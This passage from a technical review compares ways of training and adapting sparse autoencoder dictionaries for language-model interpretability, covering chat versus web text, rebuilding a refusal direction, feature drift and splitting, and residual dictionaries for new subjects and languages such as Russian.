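Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary to learn a feature for them, which fits the rule of thumb from the first section. Suppose that in chat data a request and its answer average 300 tokens together, and one request in 100 is harmful. A feature that fires on one token per harmful request then fires once in 30,000 tokens, just often enough for a dictionary with 32,768 features. If only one Pile passage in 10,000 reads like a harmful request, the feature fires far too rarely.

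This test favours the chat dictionary, because the refusal direction comes entirely from requests in chat format. A direction that matters mainly in web text would probably have favoured the Pile dictionary. The team also didn't test a wider Pile dictionary, which might have learned the refusal feature. Still, just 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without the answers, were enough to train a third dictionary that also rebuilt the direction better than the Pile dictionary.

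### Training text and model version

A chat model is a base model, trained only to predict text, that developers have fine-tuned on conversations. To check whether the chat dictionary's advantage depended on activations from the fine-tuned model, Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on activations from the base version of Qwen, using the same two sets of text. The dictionary trained on base-model activations and chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on chat-model activations and Pile text. For this task, the choice of text therefore mattered more than the model version.

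This fits evidence that dictionaries often transfer between the base and chat versions of a model. The same team had earlier found that base-model dictionaries worked well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, apart from a small number of unusually large activations. The dictionaries did not transfer for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually heavily. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar transfer for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Base and chat dictionaries performed almost identically in the instruction-tuned model at every layer tested except the deepest.

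In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the text from that of changing the model, using six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained dictionaries with 65,536 features on base-model activations from web text. Switching the test text from web to chat raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3% (apparently percentage points). The Qwen models showed little change in either case, perhaps because their pretraining already included many conversations.

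The 5% figure is less reliable because it compares unexplained variance on two different kinds of text. In a sounder comparison, on the same chat activations, the base dictionaries left about 9% more variance unexplained than dictionaries trained on chat text and chat-model activations. The chat dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the gap would probably have been larger with equal training.

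Why should a base-model dictionary work on a chat model at all? One explanation is that the two models' activations are nearly identical. Galichin and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, since 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, had base and chat activations with a cosine similarity below 0.9. They propose "feature drift", meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and adds few new ones. They support this with two ratios, calculated on the tokens where the models differ:

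$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{\lvert A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}} \rvert}{\lvert A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}} \rvert}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of features that fire on the same token in the base and chat models. The explained ratio (ER) was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio (IR) was between 0.1 and 0.5, so with 100 features active on each token, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

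These results show that the old features can describe much of the changed activations, but they don't rule out new features. An ER below 1 is easy to reach on tokens selected because the two activations are far apart. A base dictionary also has no feature for a direction that first appears in fine-tuning, so most of that direction would end up in the reconstruction error.

Galichin and colleagues also tried to rebuild the refusal direction of Gemma-2-2B from their web-text dictionary. Using the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, they reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction. Choosing features by their response in the base model gave 0.34, and the two sets shared only five features. So different features respond to harmful requests after fine-tuning, as the drift account predicts. But even the better set captured only about a quarter of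 the direction's squared length. The web-text dictionary can express part of refusal by combining many features, whereas in the chat dictionary of Kissane and colleagues a single feature expressed most of it. Fine-tuning may well reuse what the base model already represents, while the dictionary's training text determines which of those representations get their own feature.

### Feature splitting when the text is narrow

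One of the team, asked whether training only on refusals would give even better refusal features than chat text, guessed that such narrow data would cause an inconvenient amount of feature splitting. A dictionary of the same width could use its spare capacity to give niche combinations their own features, so that fewer features fire at once. The chat dictionary may already show a little of this splitting, since two of its top three features fire at the end of harmful requests, but those two could also reflect a distinction that the model itself makes.

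According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), every input gets its own feature as the dictionary's width grows towards infinity. Reconstruction is then perfect, but the features are useless for finding anything the inputs have in common.

How soon a dictionary approaches this limit depends on the variety of the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies optimal dictionaries mathematically. Without a sparsity penalty, the narrowest optimal dictionary needs one feature for each ray required to cover all the data points, with every ray starting at the dictionary's constant vector. Cross-shaped data requires four features, and a 30-feature dictionary trained on such data had only four active features in an optimal solution. Splitting can therefore stop, at least for data this simple. Real activations don't fall on a few exact rays, so a wide dictionary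 for a narrow topic can still split its features much further.

To tell whether a wider dictionary is finding new concepts or splitting old ones, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compare each feature in a large dictionary with every feature in a smaller one. They call a feature novel if its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction feature, because it mostly refines or repeats what the smaller dictionary already represents. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

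Researchers can check the labels by adding features to the smaller dictionary one at a time. Bussmann and Leask did this in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, with GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features.

| Effect of adding the feature | Novel features | Refined or repeated features |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error fell | 628 | 281 |
| Reconstruction error rose | 29 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel features helped when added to the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart there. Most of the other features did harm, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information and adding them counted it twice. But almost a third of these others helped, so the boundary between the two groups isn't sharp, and Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary. Some novel features may also be due to chance, since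 even two dictionaries of the same width differ.

Refined features can also be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can learn six features, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one. This representation is sparser but contains no new information. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes splitting, absorption and this kind of composition as problems that all worsen as dictionaries get wider.

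If the conjecture about narrow data is right, the share of novel features should fall faster on narrow text than on broad text as the dictionary gets wider. Leask and colleagues used the same text for all their GPT-2 dictionaries and varied only the width, so their results don't test this.

### Birds, scans and medical questions

The nearest test comes from images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on the activations of two image models. One dataset, CUB, has only bird photographs, and the other, COCO, has everyday scenes with many kinds of objects. On COCO, the reconstruction error on test images fell steadily as the dictionaries grew. On CUB, it rose for two of the three designs shown, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The researchers suggest that the larger dictionaries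 overfitted because the bird images were too simple for dictionaries of that size.

They also measured how well features matched human labels for the images, such as the shape of a bird's bill. For the same two designs on CUB, using one of the image models, the match was best at 512 and 256 features and then declined. On COCO it stayed level or kept improving. Both results fit the conjecture, but CUB is also much smaller, with about 12,000 images. Each image provides one activation, so even with all the images, the widest dictionary would have had only about three activations per feature. A large and varied set of bird photographs might have supported a dictionary that wide, and the experiment can't separate lack of variety from lack of data.

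Some spare features stop firing instead of splitting or overfitting, like the unused ones in the cross example. *Med-SegLens* (2026) studied dictionaries for a model that outlines structures in medical images. The widest dictionaries had more splitting and many more dead features, and the middle of three widths worked best.

An experiment with clinical text seems to contradict the conjecture. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. On medical text, these dictionaries explained a 15–20% larger share of the variance than Gemma Scope did at comparable L0. Their features included some for infectious mononucleosis and for the sense of taste. The Gemma Scope features the paper lists for comparison were mostly for ordinary words, such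 as "often" and "used".

O'Neill and colleagues argue that broad training text causes splitting and absorption and that a narrow domain reduces both, but they don't measure either one in their dictionaries. Their scores show that a written description of a feature can predict well when it fires, which would also be true of a feature that covers only a small part of a split concept. Better reconstruction doesn't confirm the reduction either, since splitting can improve reconstruction.

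The reconstruction gain may be partly due to layout, because all the text was in one standard question-and-answer format, which a dictionary trained on it could reconstruct very well. The paper also doesn't describe a separate test set. The widest dictionary had only 47 training tokens per feature. Koriagin and colleagues estimate that each feature needs about 1,200 unique activations, so 49 million tokens would be enough for roughly 41,000 features. The study is good evidence that a narrow dictionary can learn specific and useful features, but it doesn't settle the conjecture about splitting.

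### From kinds of text to languages

Using the wrong dictionary is likely to hurt reconstruction more between languages than between web text and chat. Both web text and chat are mostly English, so they share words and grammar, while English and Swahili mainly share more abstract features. The gap should also depend on the layer, as the first section explained. Neither the 6 points of EV nor the delta losses should serve as an estimate for a particular pair of languages.

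A Swahili encyclopedia covers much the same range of topics as an English one, so a Swahili dictionary has plenty of concepts to learn, unlike a dictionary for a narrow subject such as birds. The risk comes from small or one-sided collections of text. For some languages with little text, translations of the Bible make up a large part of what is available, and a wide dictionary trained on them could split religious concepts very finely and still lack features for ordinary ones. It makes sense to choose the width to suit the text. By the same estimate, 10 million tokens would support about 8,000 features, and fewer if the text is repetitive.

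The blue square example suggests an advantage of separate dictionaries. In a multilingual dictionary, language can correspond to colour and meaning to shape. Suppose there are 21 languages and 1,000 concepts. A dictionary could represent them with 1,021 features, two active at a time, or with 21,000 features such as "bridge in Swahili", one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement if the dictionary is wide enough. In a Swahili-only dictionary the language never changes, so there is nothing to gain from combining it with each concept.

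The finding that text matters more than the model version is harder to apply to a model that has had continued pretraining on a new language. This changes a model more than chat fine-tuning does, and can teach it words and facts that the base model never had. A dictionary trained on the base model could miss them, whatever text was used.

The refusal test, however, could be adapted directly. Swahili sorts its nouns into classes that change the form of verbs and adjectives. Researchers could collect pairs of sentences that differ only in noun class, calculate the average difference in activations, and count how many features each dictionary needs to rebuild it. Both dictionaries would rebuild the same direction, which would avoid the problem of comparing EV between languages.

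## Fine-tuned, fresh and residual dictionaries compared on textbooks

Kissane and colleagues had hundreds of millions of tokens for each kind of text, but a specialised subject or a small language may have only a few million. In October 2024, Jacob Drori posted an early comparison of three options, including training a new dictionary, on the forum LessWrong. He trained on collections of textbooks, each in a single subject such as high-school biology or college mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject.

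Drori used activations from the residual stream at layer 12 of the first Gemma 2B and began with a general dictionary trained on web text. It had 32,768 features, 16 for each of the 2,048 numbers in an activation. One method fine-tuned this dictionary on the textbooks. Another trained a fresh dictionary of 4,096 features on the textbooks alone.

For the third option, Drori trained a residual dictionary, also with 4,096 features, on the general dictionary's error on the textbooks. The general dictionary already has features for common things such as verbs, so the residual dictionary should have more room for concepts specific to the subject. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues later proposed the same approach in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025).

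The three options take about the same computing power, because most of it goes into running the language model. Drori didn't compare them with Anthropic's method of mixing extra text on a subject into the original training data.

| | Fine-tuned | Fresh | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 32,768 | 4,096 | 4,096, plus the general 32,768 |
| Loss recovered on textbooks | Slightly more | Slightly more | Slightly less |
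| Typical feature's frequency in web text | Same as in the general dictionary | Higher than in the residual dictionary | Lowest |
| Similarity to the general dictionary's features | Almost identical | Higher than for the residual dictionary | Lowest |
| Features marked as especially good | Not rated | 7 | 22 of 200 |

### Loss recovered

The model predicts textbooks less well when the general dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations. Drori measured how much of this damage each option repaired:

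$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_G - L}{L_G - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss with the original activations, $L_G$ the loss with the general dictionary, and $L$ the loss with the new one. If these are 2.50, 2.80 and 2.65, the new dictionary has recovered half of the loss. (The formula in the post gives the fraction still missing, which is one minus this, but the post calls it the fraction recovered.)

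The fine-tuned and fresh dictionaries tended to do slightly better than the residual one at comparable L0, where the residual option's L0 counts the active features of both its dictionaries. The fresh dictionary's result is impressive because it had only an eighth as many features as the fine-tuned one, but it only had to reconstruct one subject. Drori didn't report how well any of the new dictionaries reconstructed ordinary web text.

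The post doesn't mention separate test text either. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* estimates that a dictionary needs about 1,200 unique activations per feature, or about 5 million tokens for 4,096 features. Some of the textbook collections were smaller than that, so part of the recovered loss could come from fitting those particular books.

### Rare and new features

To measure rarity, Drori counted how often each feature fired in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Features in the residual dictionary typically fired much less often than those in the other two. Features in the fine-tuned dictionary fired at almost the same frequencies as those in the general dictionary.

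Drori measured novelty the same way as Leask and colleagues, by finding each new feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the general dictionary. The residual dictionary's features were the least similar to existing ones. The fine-tuned features were nearly the same as the originals, and their encoder directions had changed even less than their decoder directions.

A feature can be novel or rare without being useful. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction's highest cosine similarity with 32,768 other random directions is about 0.1, so noise would look very novel. Even a feature that responds to a quirk of textbook formatting would be rare on the web.

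Some of the general dictionary's error may not consist of missing features. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a linear function of the activation predicted about half of a dictionary's error vector. The remaining nonlinear error contained fewer unlearned features than the linear part, and dictionaries trained on it did worse. A residual dictionary may therefore have fewer features to learn than the size of the error suggests.

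### Blind ratings

Drori and a colleague, Wilson Wu, then took 100 random features each from the fresh and residual dictionaries for college mathematics, and wrote an explanation of each one based on the examples that activated it most strongly. They scored each explanation 0 if it had nothing to do with mathematics, 1 for something like the word "dimension", and 2 for something like the base case of a proof by induction. They didn't know which dictionary a feature came from.

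The residual features scored higher on average, and the results for biology were similar. The raters also marked features they particularly liked, including 22 of the 200 residual features and 7 of the fresh ones. The residual ones included a feature for associativity, which didn't fire on the web text at all, and one for natural selection changing how common a gene is. One of the fresh ones was for energy loss and the second law of thermodynamics.

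If the raters looked at 200 features of each kind, chance in the choice of features would produce a gap of 22 to 7 less than 1% of the time. This doesn't account for chance in training. When Ghosh and colleagues trained one design on 5 million tokens, its features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with their partners in the 500-million-token reference. A second training run on the same textbooks might give the residual dictionary a rather different set of 22.

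The ratings also favour the residual dictionary by design. A fresh dictionary needs features for verbs and punctuation, which score 0, while a residual dictionary doesn't, because the general dictionary already covers them. A lower average therefore means that the fresh dictionary has fewer mathematical features, not that those features are worse. Having fewer is still a disadvantage for anyone who wants to find as many as possible.

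Drori calls the conclusions tentative, since they come from one layer of one model and a few subjects. The subjects were all in English, and the ratings depended on two people's subjective judgment. The dictionaries also differed in width, although the general and residual ones together had only an eighth more features than the fine-tuned one.

### Better reconstruction without new features

Drori left the fine-tuned dictionary out of the ratings because its features had the same top examples as the general dictionary's. Researchers interpret features mainly by reading such examples, so they would have given the fine-tuned features the same interpretations. Fine-tuning recovered as much loss as training a fresh dictionary but produced no recognisably new concepts.

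Drori's explanation is that fine-tuning made all the features very slightly more "physics-y". A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose physics text adds a component $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 to most activations, and the general dictionary misses it. Fine-tuning could add a small amount $\varepsilon\mathbf{v}$ to every decoder direction, which changes the reconstruction by

$$\varepsilon\left(\sum_i f_i\right)\mathbf{v}.$$

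With 50 active features of strength 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the change is $\mathbf{v}$, as much as a dedicated physics feature of strength 1 would contribute. If $\mathbf{v}$ is at right angles to the old directions, each feature's cosine similarity with its earlier version is about 0.9998. The encoder doesn't have to change, so every feature can keep firing on the same tokens. Moving the decoder's constant vector towards the average physics activation would have a similar effect without altering any feature.

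Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar effect in dictionaries trained from scratch. They started each feature's decoder at a random direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or higher throughout training. On Gemma-2-2B, these dictionaries explained only about 6% less variance than unrestricted ones, and their automated interpretability scores were as high. The researchers suggest that SAEs may reduce their loss mostly through small adjustments to their initial directions. The parallel with fine-tuning is loose, because their encoders were trained without this constraint, whereas Drori's fine-tuned encoders hardly changed.

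Their tests on synthetic data, cited in the first section through the survey by Shi and colleagues, show more directly that designs with similar EV can differ widely in how many true features they recover. With very unequal feature frequencies, all four designs reached an EV of about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three less than 10%.

Drori's result doesn't rule out that fine-tuning adds some features. If it had replaced 300 of the 32,768 features, less than 1% of the dictionary, the change would hardly show in a histogram.

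### Fine-tuning on retrieved text

Muhamed and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. Their "specialized SAE" is a fine-tuned general dictionary, whereas Drori uses that name for the residual dictionary. They used a few thousand tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then fine-tuned for 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens. That is about 4 million tokens, well within the size range of Drori's textbook collections.

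They compared several ways of finding the text. Keyword search did worse than dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each passage into a vector and the search returns passages with vectors close to those of the seed text. The difference was largest on physics questions in an unfamiliar format. They also tried re-ranking the results by how well each passage $z$ matched the seed text $z'$ as training material:

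$$\text{score}(z, z') = \nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$$

The score is high if a training step on $z$ would also reduce the dictionary's loss on $z'$. Using this score gave only a small further improvement. Fine-tuning on unselected web text was the least effective. The results were much the same on toxic text, where the seed was about 4,000 tokens.

Their test of how many rare physics terms the features cover has the weakness that Drori's result exposed. It counts the words that each feature promotes in the model's output, which depend on the feature's decoder direction. If fine-tuning shifts every decoder direction slightly toward physics terms, the test could count more of them even if the features fire on the same text as before.

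Their appendix allows a more direct check, with explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the active features among the first few in each dictionary. Of the six features active both before and after fine-tuning, four kept nearly the same explanation, including one for abbreviated journal names. The explanations for the other two changed, one from punctuation in lists to the word "by" before a variable. A seventh feature, for academic writing, was active only after fine-tuning. The sample is tiny, and Claude might describe the same feature differently on a second try, but the results suggest more change than Drori saw.

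### Weighting the worst reconstructions

Muhamed and colleagues also fine-tuned with the tilted loss described earlier, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed activations. Its gradient weights each activation $i$ in a batch by

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,tL_j}}.$$

At the lower setting, $t = 500$, an activation gets about 22,000 times the weight of another whose loss is just 0.02 lower, so the few activations with the highest loss in each batch largely determine the training updates. Raising $t$ to a billion left the coverage of rare words in the toxic text unchanged, but in physics papers it made more features fire less often than in the baseline dictionary.

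On physics papers, the tilted dictionaries reconstructed about as well as the ordinary fine-tuned ones when L0 was between 85 and 100, but worse outside that range. The explanations of their features were better at predicting when a feature would fire. Ordinary fine-tuning improved reconstruction over the baseline but did not improve these predictions.

The better explanations are only weak evidence of better features. Heap et al. (2026) found that dictionaries for randomly initialised language models can get automated interpretability scores similar to those of dictionaries for trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). Muhamed and colleagues suggest using the tilted loss for languages such as Swahili and Icelandic, but all their data is in English.

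### Removing gender from a classifier

In their most practical test, Muhamed and colleagues used dictionaries to repair a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. To repair it, they found the dictionary features that the classifier depends on and switched off those related to gender. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on male professors, female professors, male nurses or female nurses, whichever was lowest.

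| Dictionary | After switching features off | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 features | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| General, then fine-tuned | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut to 4,096 features, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Without any repair, the worst group's accuracy was 24.4%. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionaries on 8 million tokens from the Pile that they found using just five biographies. This raised the worst group's accuracy by 12.5 points, but the gain was only half a point when they also retrained the classifier.

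The fine-tuned dictionary had 908 features active above a fixed threshold, compared with 602 in the general one. The new features included some for gendered names and for nursing. The extra features could also mean the dictionary had become less sparse, which would make gender easier to pick out. The experiment didn't include a general dictionary fine-tuned for just as long on random text, which would have been a useful control.

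The cut-down dictionary is the best evidence that fine-tuning can supply missing features. It kept an arbitrary eighth of the general dictionary, and fine-tuning raised the worst group's accuracy from 48.6% to 78.8%. Drori's general dictionary was intact and already reconstructed English textbooks fairly well, so small adjustments could remove much of the remaining error. When a dictionary lacks basic features, small adjustments can't replace them, and training is more likely to change what individual features respond to. A mostly English dictionary may have this problem with Swahili, since it could lack features even for common Swahili words.

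## Adding Russian and six other languages to an English dictionary

Koriagin and colleagues applied the residual approach to whole languages in 2025. Their method, SAE Boost, added a separate set of features to an English dictionary for each of Russian, Japanese, Portuguese, Italian, Dutch, Polish and German. They did the same for two kinds of English text, chemistry and United Nations debates.

Their English dictionary reconstructs activations after the 24th layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, one of Alibaba's base models. They trained it on English web pages from FineWeb-Edu, with an average of 50 active features per token. The paper doesn't give the dictionary's width. They trained each residual dictionary on 1 billion tokens. Each has 1,024 features, with an average of five active per token. They repeated some tests with the Llama Scope dictionary for layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

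### Training on the old dictionary's error

The method first runs an activation $\mathbf{x}$ through the English dictionary, whose weights stay frozen, and calculates the error $\mathbf{e}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}, \qquad \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rule that switches most features off. The residual dictionary then predicts the error from the same activation:

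$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \mathbf{W}^{res}_{dec}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{res}_{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{res}_{enc})$$

Training on Russian text reduces $\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2$ while keeping few features active. The final reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}$. Because the residual encoder takes $\mathbf{x}$ as input, not $\mathbf{e}$, the two dictionaries can run in parallel and together form one wider dictionary. The old features keep their index numbers, weights and interpretations.

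The residual decoder has no constant vector like $\mathbf{b}_{dec}$. Such a vector would change every reconstruction, including those of English text. Without it, the residual dictionary outputs zero whenever none of its features fires, so the old reconstruction doesn't change. The Russian features stayed off on nearly all general English text, where EV remained at 0.719 and L0 at 50.

The English dictionary's reconstructions of Russian activations may all be off by roughly the same vector. To correct that, the residual dictionary would then need a feature that fires on almost every Russian token, which would use up about one of the five active features. The EV formula in the first section penalizes constant errors, so this feature could account for some of the improvement on Russian. Koriagin and colleagues could have measured its contribution by adding only a constant vector for Russian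 to the English dictionary, but they don't report such a test.

### Results in seven languages

The next table gives their results for Qwen. The last column is the improvement divided by the variance that the English dictionary had left unexplained.

| Language | EV before | EV after | L0 before / after | Missing variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.568 | 0.744 | 48 / 53 | 41% |
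| German | 0.559 | 0.733 | 52 / 57 | 39% |
| Italian | 0.543 | 0.742 | 53 / 58 | 44% |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 0.735 | 54 / 59 | 43% |
| Polish | 0.510 | 0.748 | 52 / 57 | 49% |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 57 / 62 | 50% |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 | 58 / 63 | 53% |

Before adaptation, EV is highest for the Germanic languages, followed by the Romance languages, the two Slavic languages and Japanese, which matches their order of distance from English. Polish is 5 points ahead of Russian, perhaps because it uses the Latin alphabet. EV also depends on the variance of each language's activations, so this order is at best weak evidence that distance from English matters.

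The before-and-after comparison is sounder because it uses the same text. L0 rose by five in every language, so part of each gain comes from using more features. Letting the old dictionary use five more features would have been a useful control, though five extra features are unlikely to explain gains of 17 to 35 points.

Koriagin and colleagues also inserted the reconstructions into Qwen and measured its prediction loss on Russian. With the English dictionary alone, the loss was 4.716, equivalent to choosing among about 112 equally likely tokens. Adding the Russian features lowered it to 2.060, or about 8 tokens. They don't give the loss with the original activations, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from reconstruction error.

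One reason 1,024 features can do so much is that they fire often. With five active at a time, the average feature fires on one Russian token in 205. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a feature needs to fire on about one token in 1,024 to get a place in this dictionary. A mixed dictionary of 32,768 features would have the same limit for Russian-only features if Russian made up about 3% of its training text. At that limit, the residual dictionary probably covers frequent endings, function words and word fragments, but not thousands of ordinary Russian nouns. It may include somewhat rarer features than this estimate implies, because the English dictionary already covers some of the features that occur in Russian text.

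Another reason may be that a few directions account for much of the error in a new language. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* found that the largest directions in a GPT-2 dictionary's error had a standard deviation of 4 to 9 on German and French Wikipedia, compared with about 3 on English web text. Their variance was therefore roughly two to nine times as large. On code, the largest direction had indentation spaces at one end and fragments of variable and function names at the other. If that is typical, the first features in a residual dictionary for code would mostly describe layout.

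### A smaller gain for Llama

The Llama Scope dictionary started out much better on Russian. Its EV was 0.657, nearly as high as the 0.672 on general English text, and the residual dictionary raised it to 0.713. That recovers 16% of the missing variance, compared with 50% for Qwen. On chemistry, both models' residual dictionaries recovered 34%, so Llama's isn't worse in general.

The difference is probably due to the training text. Llama Scope's corpus contains some text in other languages, while FineWeb-Edu is an English collection. That small amount of other-language text may have already given the Llama dictionary much of the improvement that Qwen's got from the residual dictionary. The two models may also represent Russian differently, and this experiment can't separate the two causes. Either way, adding a residual dictionary to one trained on a broader mix will probably help less than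 the Qwen table suggests.

In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, steering with Llama Scope produced almost no output in the intended language. The dictionary reconstructs Russian about as well as English, at least at layer 24, which is further evidence that a lack of multilingual text wasn't the main cause of the failure.

### Alternatives tested on Russian

Koriagin and colleagues compared SAE Boost with three other ways to adapt the Qwen dictionary, each also trained on 1 billion Russian tokens.

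One alternative adds 1,024 new features to the English dictionary and trains only those. Another, called stitching, fine-tunes the whole dictionary on Russian, then puts the 1,024 features whose directions changed most into the original dictionary. Bussmann and Leask had used the term for adding novel features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Full fine-tuning keeps the whole retrained dictionary.

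| Method | Russian EV | Russian L0 | General English EV | General English L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.455 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Residual dictionary | 0.725 | 62 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Added features | 0.741 | 71 | 0.708 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.505 | 60 | 0.702 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.829 | 50 | 0.517 | 66 |

Full fine-tuning was far ahead on all three kinds of new text in the comparison, although the paper credits SAE Boost with the best performance. That claim makes sense only among methods that preserve the general dictionary, and even there it is too strong. Added features had a higher EV than SAE Boost on Russian and on chemistry (0.726 against 0.716) and tied with it on the UN debates. SAE Boost's residual dictionary did have two advantages: it came close with fewer active features, and it reduced performance on English less.

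Added features and a residual dictionary are almost the same method. If the old features are frozen and fire exactly as before, training the new ones to complete the reconstruction gives the same error as training them on what the old ones missed:

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-(\hat{\mathbf{x}}+\hat{\mathbf{e}})\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2$$

The differences in the table must therefore come from details such as the starting values and the limit on active features. If the old and new features share one limit, a new feature can displace an old one. The residual dictionary avoids this because it has its own limit. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that competition between old and new features explains the loss on English, but they don't say how they applied the limit to the widened dictionary.

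Much of the added features' lead on Russian may come from their higher L0. On the UN debates, Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of active features in the residual dictionary. Increasing it from 5 to 10 raised total L0 from 61 to 66 and EV from 0.774 to 0.781. With 20, L0 was 76 and EV was 0.788. At that rate, nine more active features would raise EV by about 0.01, while added features led by 0.016 on Russian. At the same L0, the two methods would probably have nearly equal EV.

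Full fine-tuning raised the EV on Russian by 37 points, but stitching the 1,024 features that changed most into the original dictionary raised it by only 5. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that these features couldn't capture new concepts because they started out as features for general English. The result also fits the calculation in the previous section, where fine-tuning improves reconstruction through small adjustments to many features, so no small group accounts for the improvement. Moving a group back among unadjusted features can even cause double counting.

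### How much fine-tuning forgets

After full fine-tuning on Russian, EV on English fell from 0.719 to 0.517, even though L0 rose from 50 to 66. The dictionary used more features but reconstructed English less well, so the drop in EV would be even larger at equal L0. This is the catastrophic forgetting described in the first section, and it happened with English text as well.

| Text used for fine-tuning | EV on that text | General English EV | General English L0 |
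|---|---|---|---|
| Russian web pages | 0.829 | 0.517 | 66 |
| UN debates | 0.850 | 0.515 | 81 |
| Chemistry | 0.837 | 0.448 | 95 |

Chemistry did more damage than Russian, even though chemistry texts use English words. Russian web pages cover a wide range of topics, so features for politics or food may stay in use if the model shares them between Russian and English. Chemistry texts activate few of those features. Variety of topics may therefore protect a dictionary about as well as a common language does, but three runs are too few to establish this.

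Fine-tuning on Russian alone gives English no weight in the loss, but it affects some features more than others. A feature that never fires on Russian isn't updated by the reconstruction error, so it could survive. Features that fire in both languages adapt to Russian, and so does the decoder's constant vector, which is also part of every English reconstruction. Some training recipes also train silent features to reduce the remaining error, which would turn English-only features into Russian ones. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure how much each change contributed.

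Training length probably also matters. Drori found that features hardly changed after fine-tuning on datasets of at most 10 million tokens, whereas this experiment used a billion.

Forgetting is a problem only if the fine-tuned dictionary has to replace the original. A group could keep both, using the original for English (EV 0.719) and the fine-tuned copy for Russian (EV 0.829). The residual dictionary achieved 72% of fine-tuning's improvement on Russian and used 12 more active features per token, but it stores only 1,024 extra features, and each feature number keeps the same meaning in both languages. In the fine-tuned copy, feature 500 may no longer respond to what it did before.

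Fine-tuning on a mix of old and new text is the obvious way to reduce forgetting. Koriagin and colleagues tried several mixes and training lengths for the UN debates and plotted EV on the debates against EV on general English. On the plot, SAE Boost came closer than any of these runs to high EV on both. However, they give no numbers for the runs, and SAE Boost has the advantage of 1,024 additional features. They also didn't try mixed fine-tuning on Russian, where the old and new text differ much more. SAE Boost needs no general text, which helps if the original training mix is private.

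### Running several residual dictionaries together

A user who works with several kinds of text would want to use all the residual dictionaries at once. Koriagin and colleagues tested this with the dictionaries for Russian, chemistry and the UN debates.

| Test text | Its own residual dictionary | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.725 (L0 62) | 0.714 (L0 66) |
| Chemistry | 0.716 (L0 52) | 0.711 (L0 54) |
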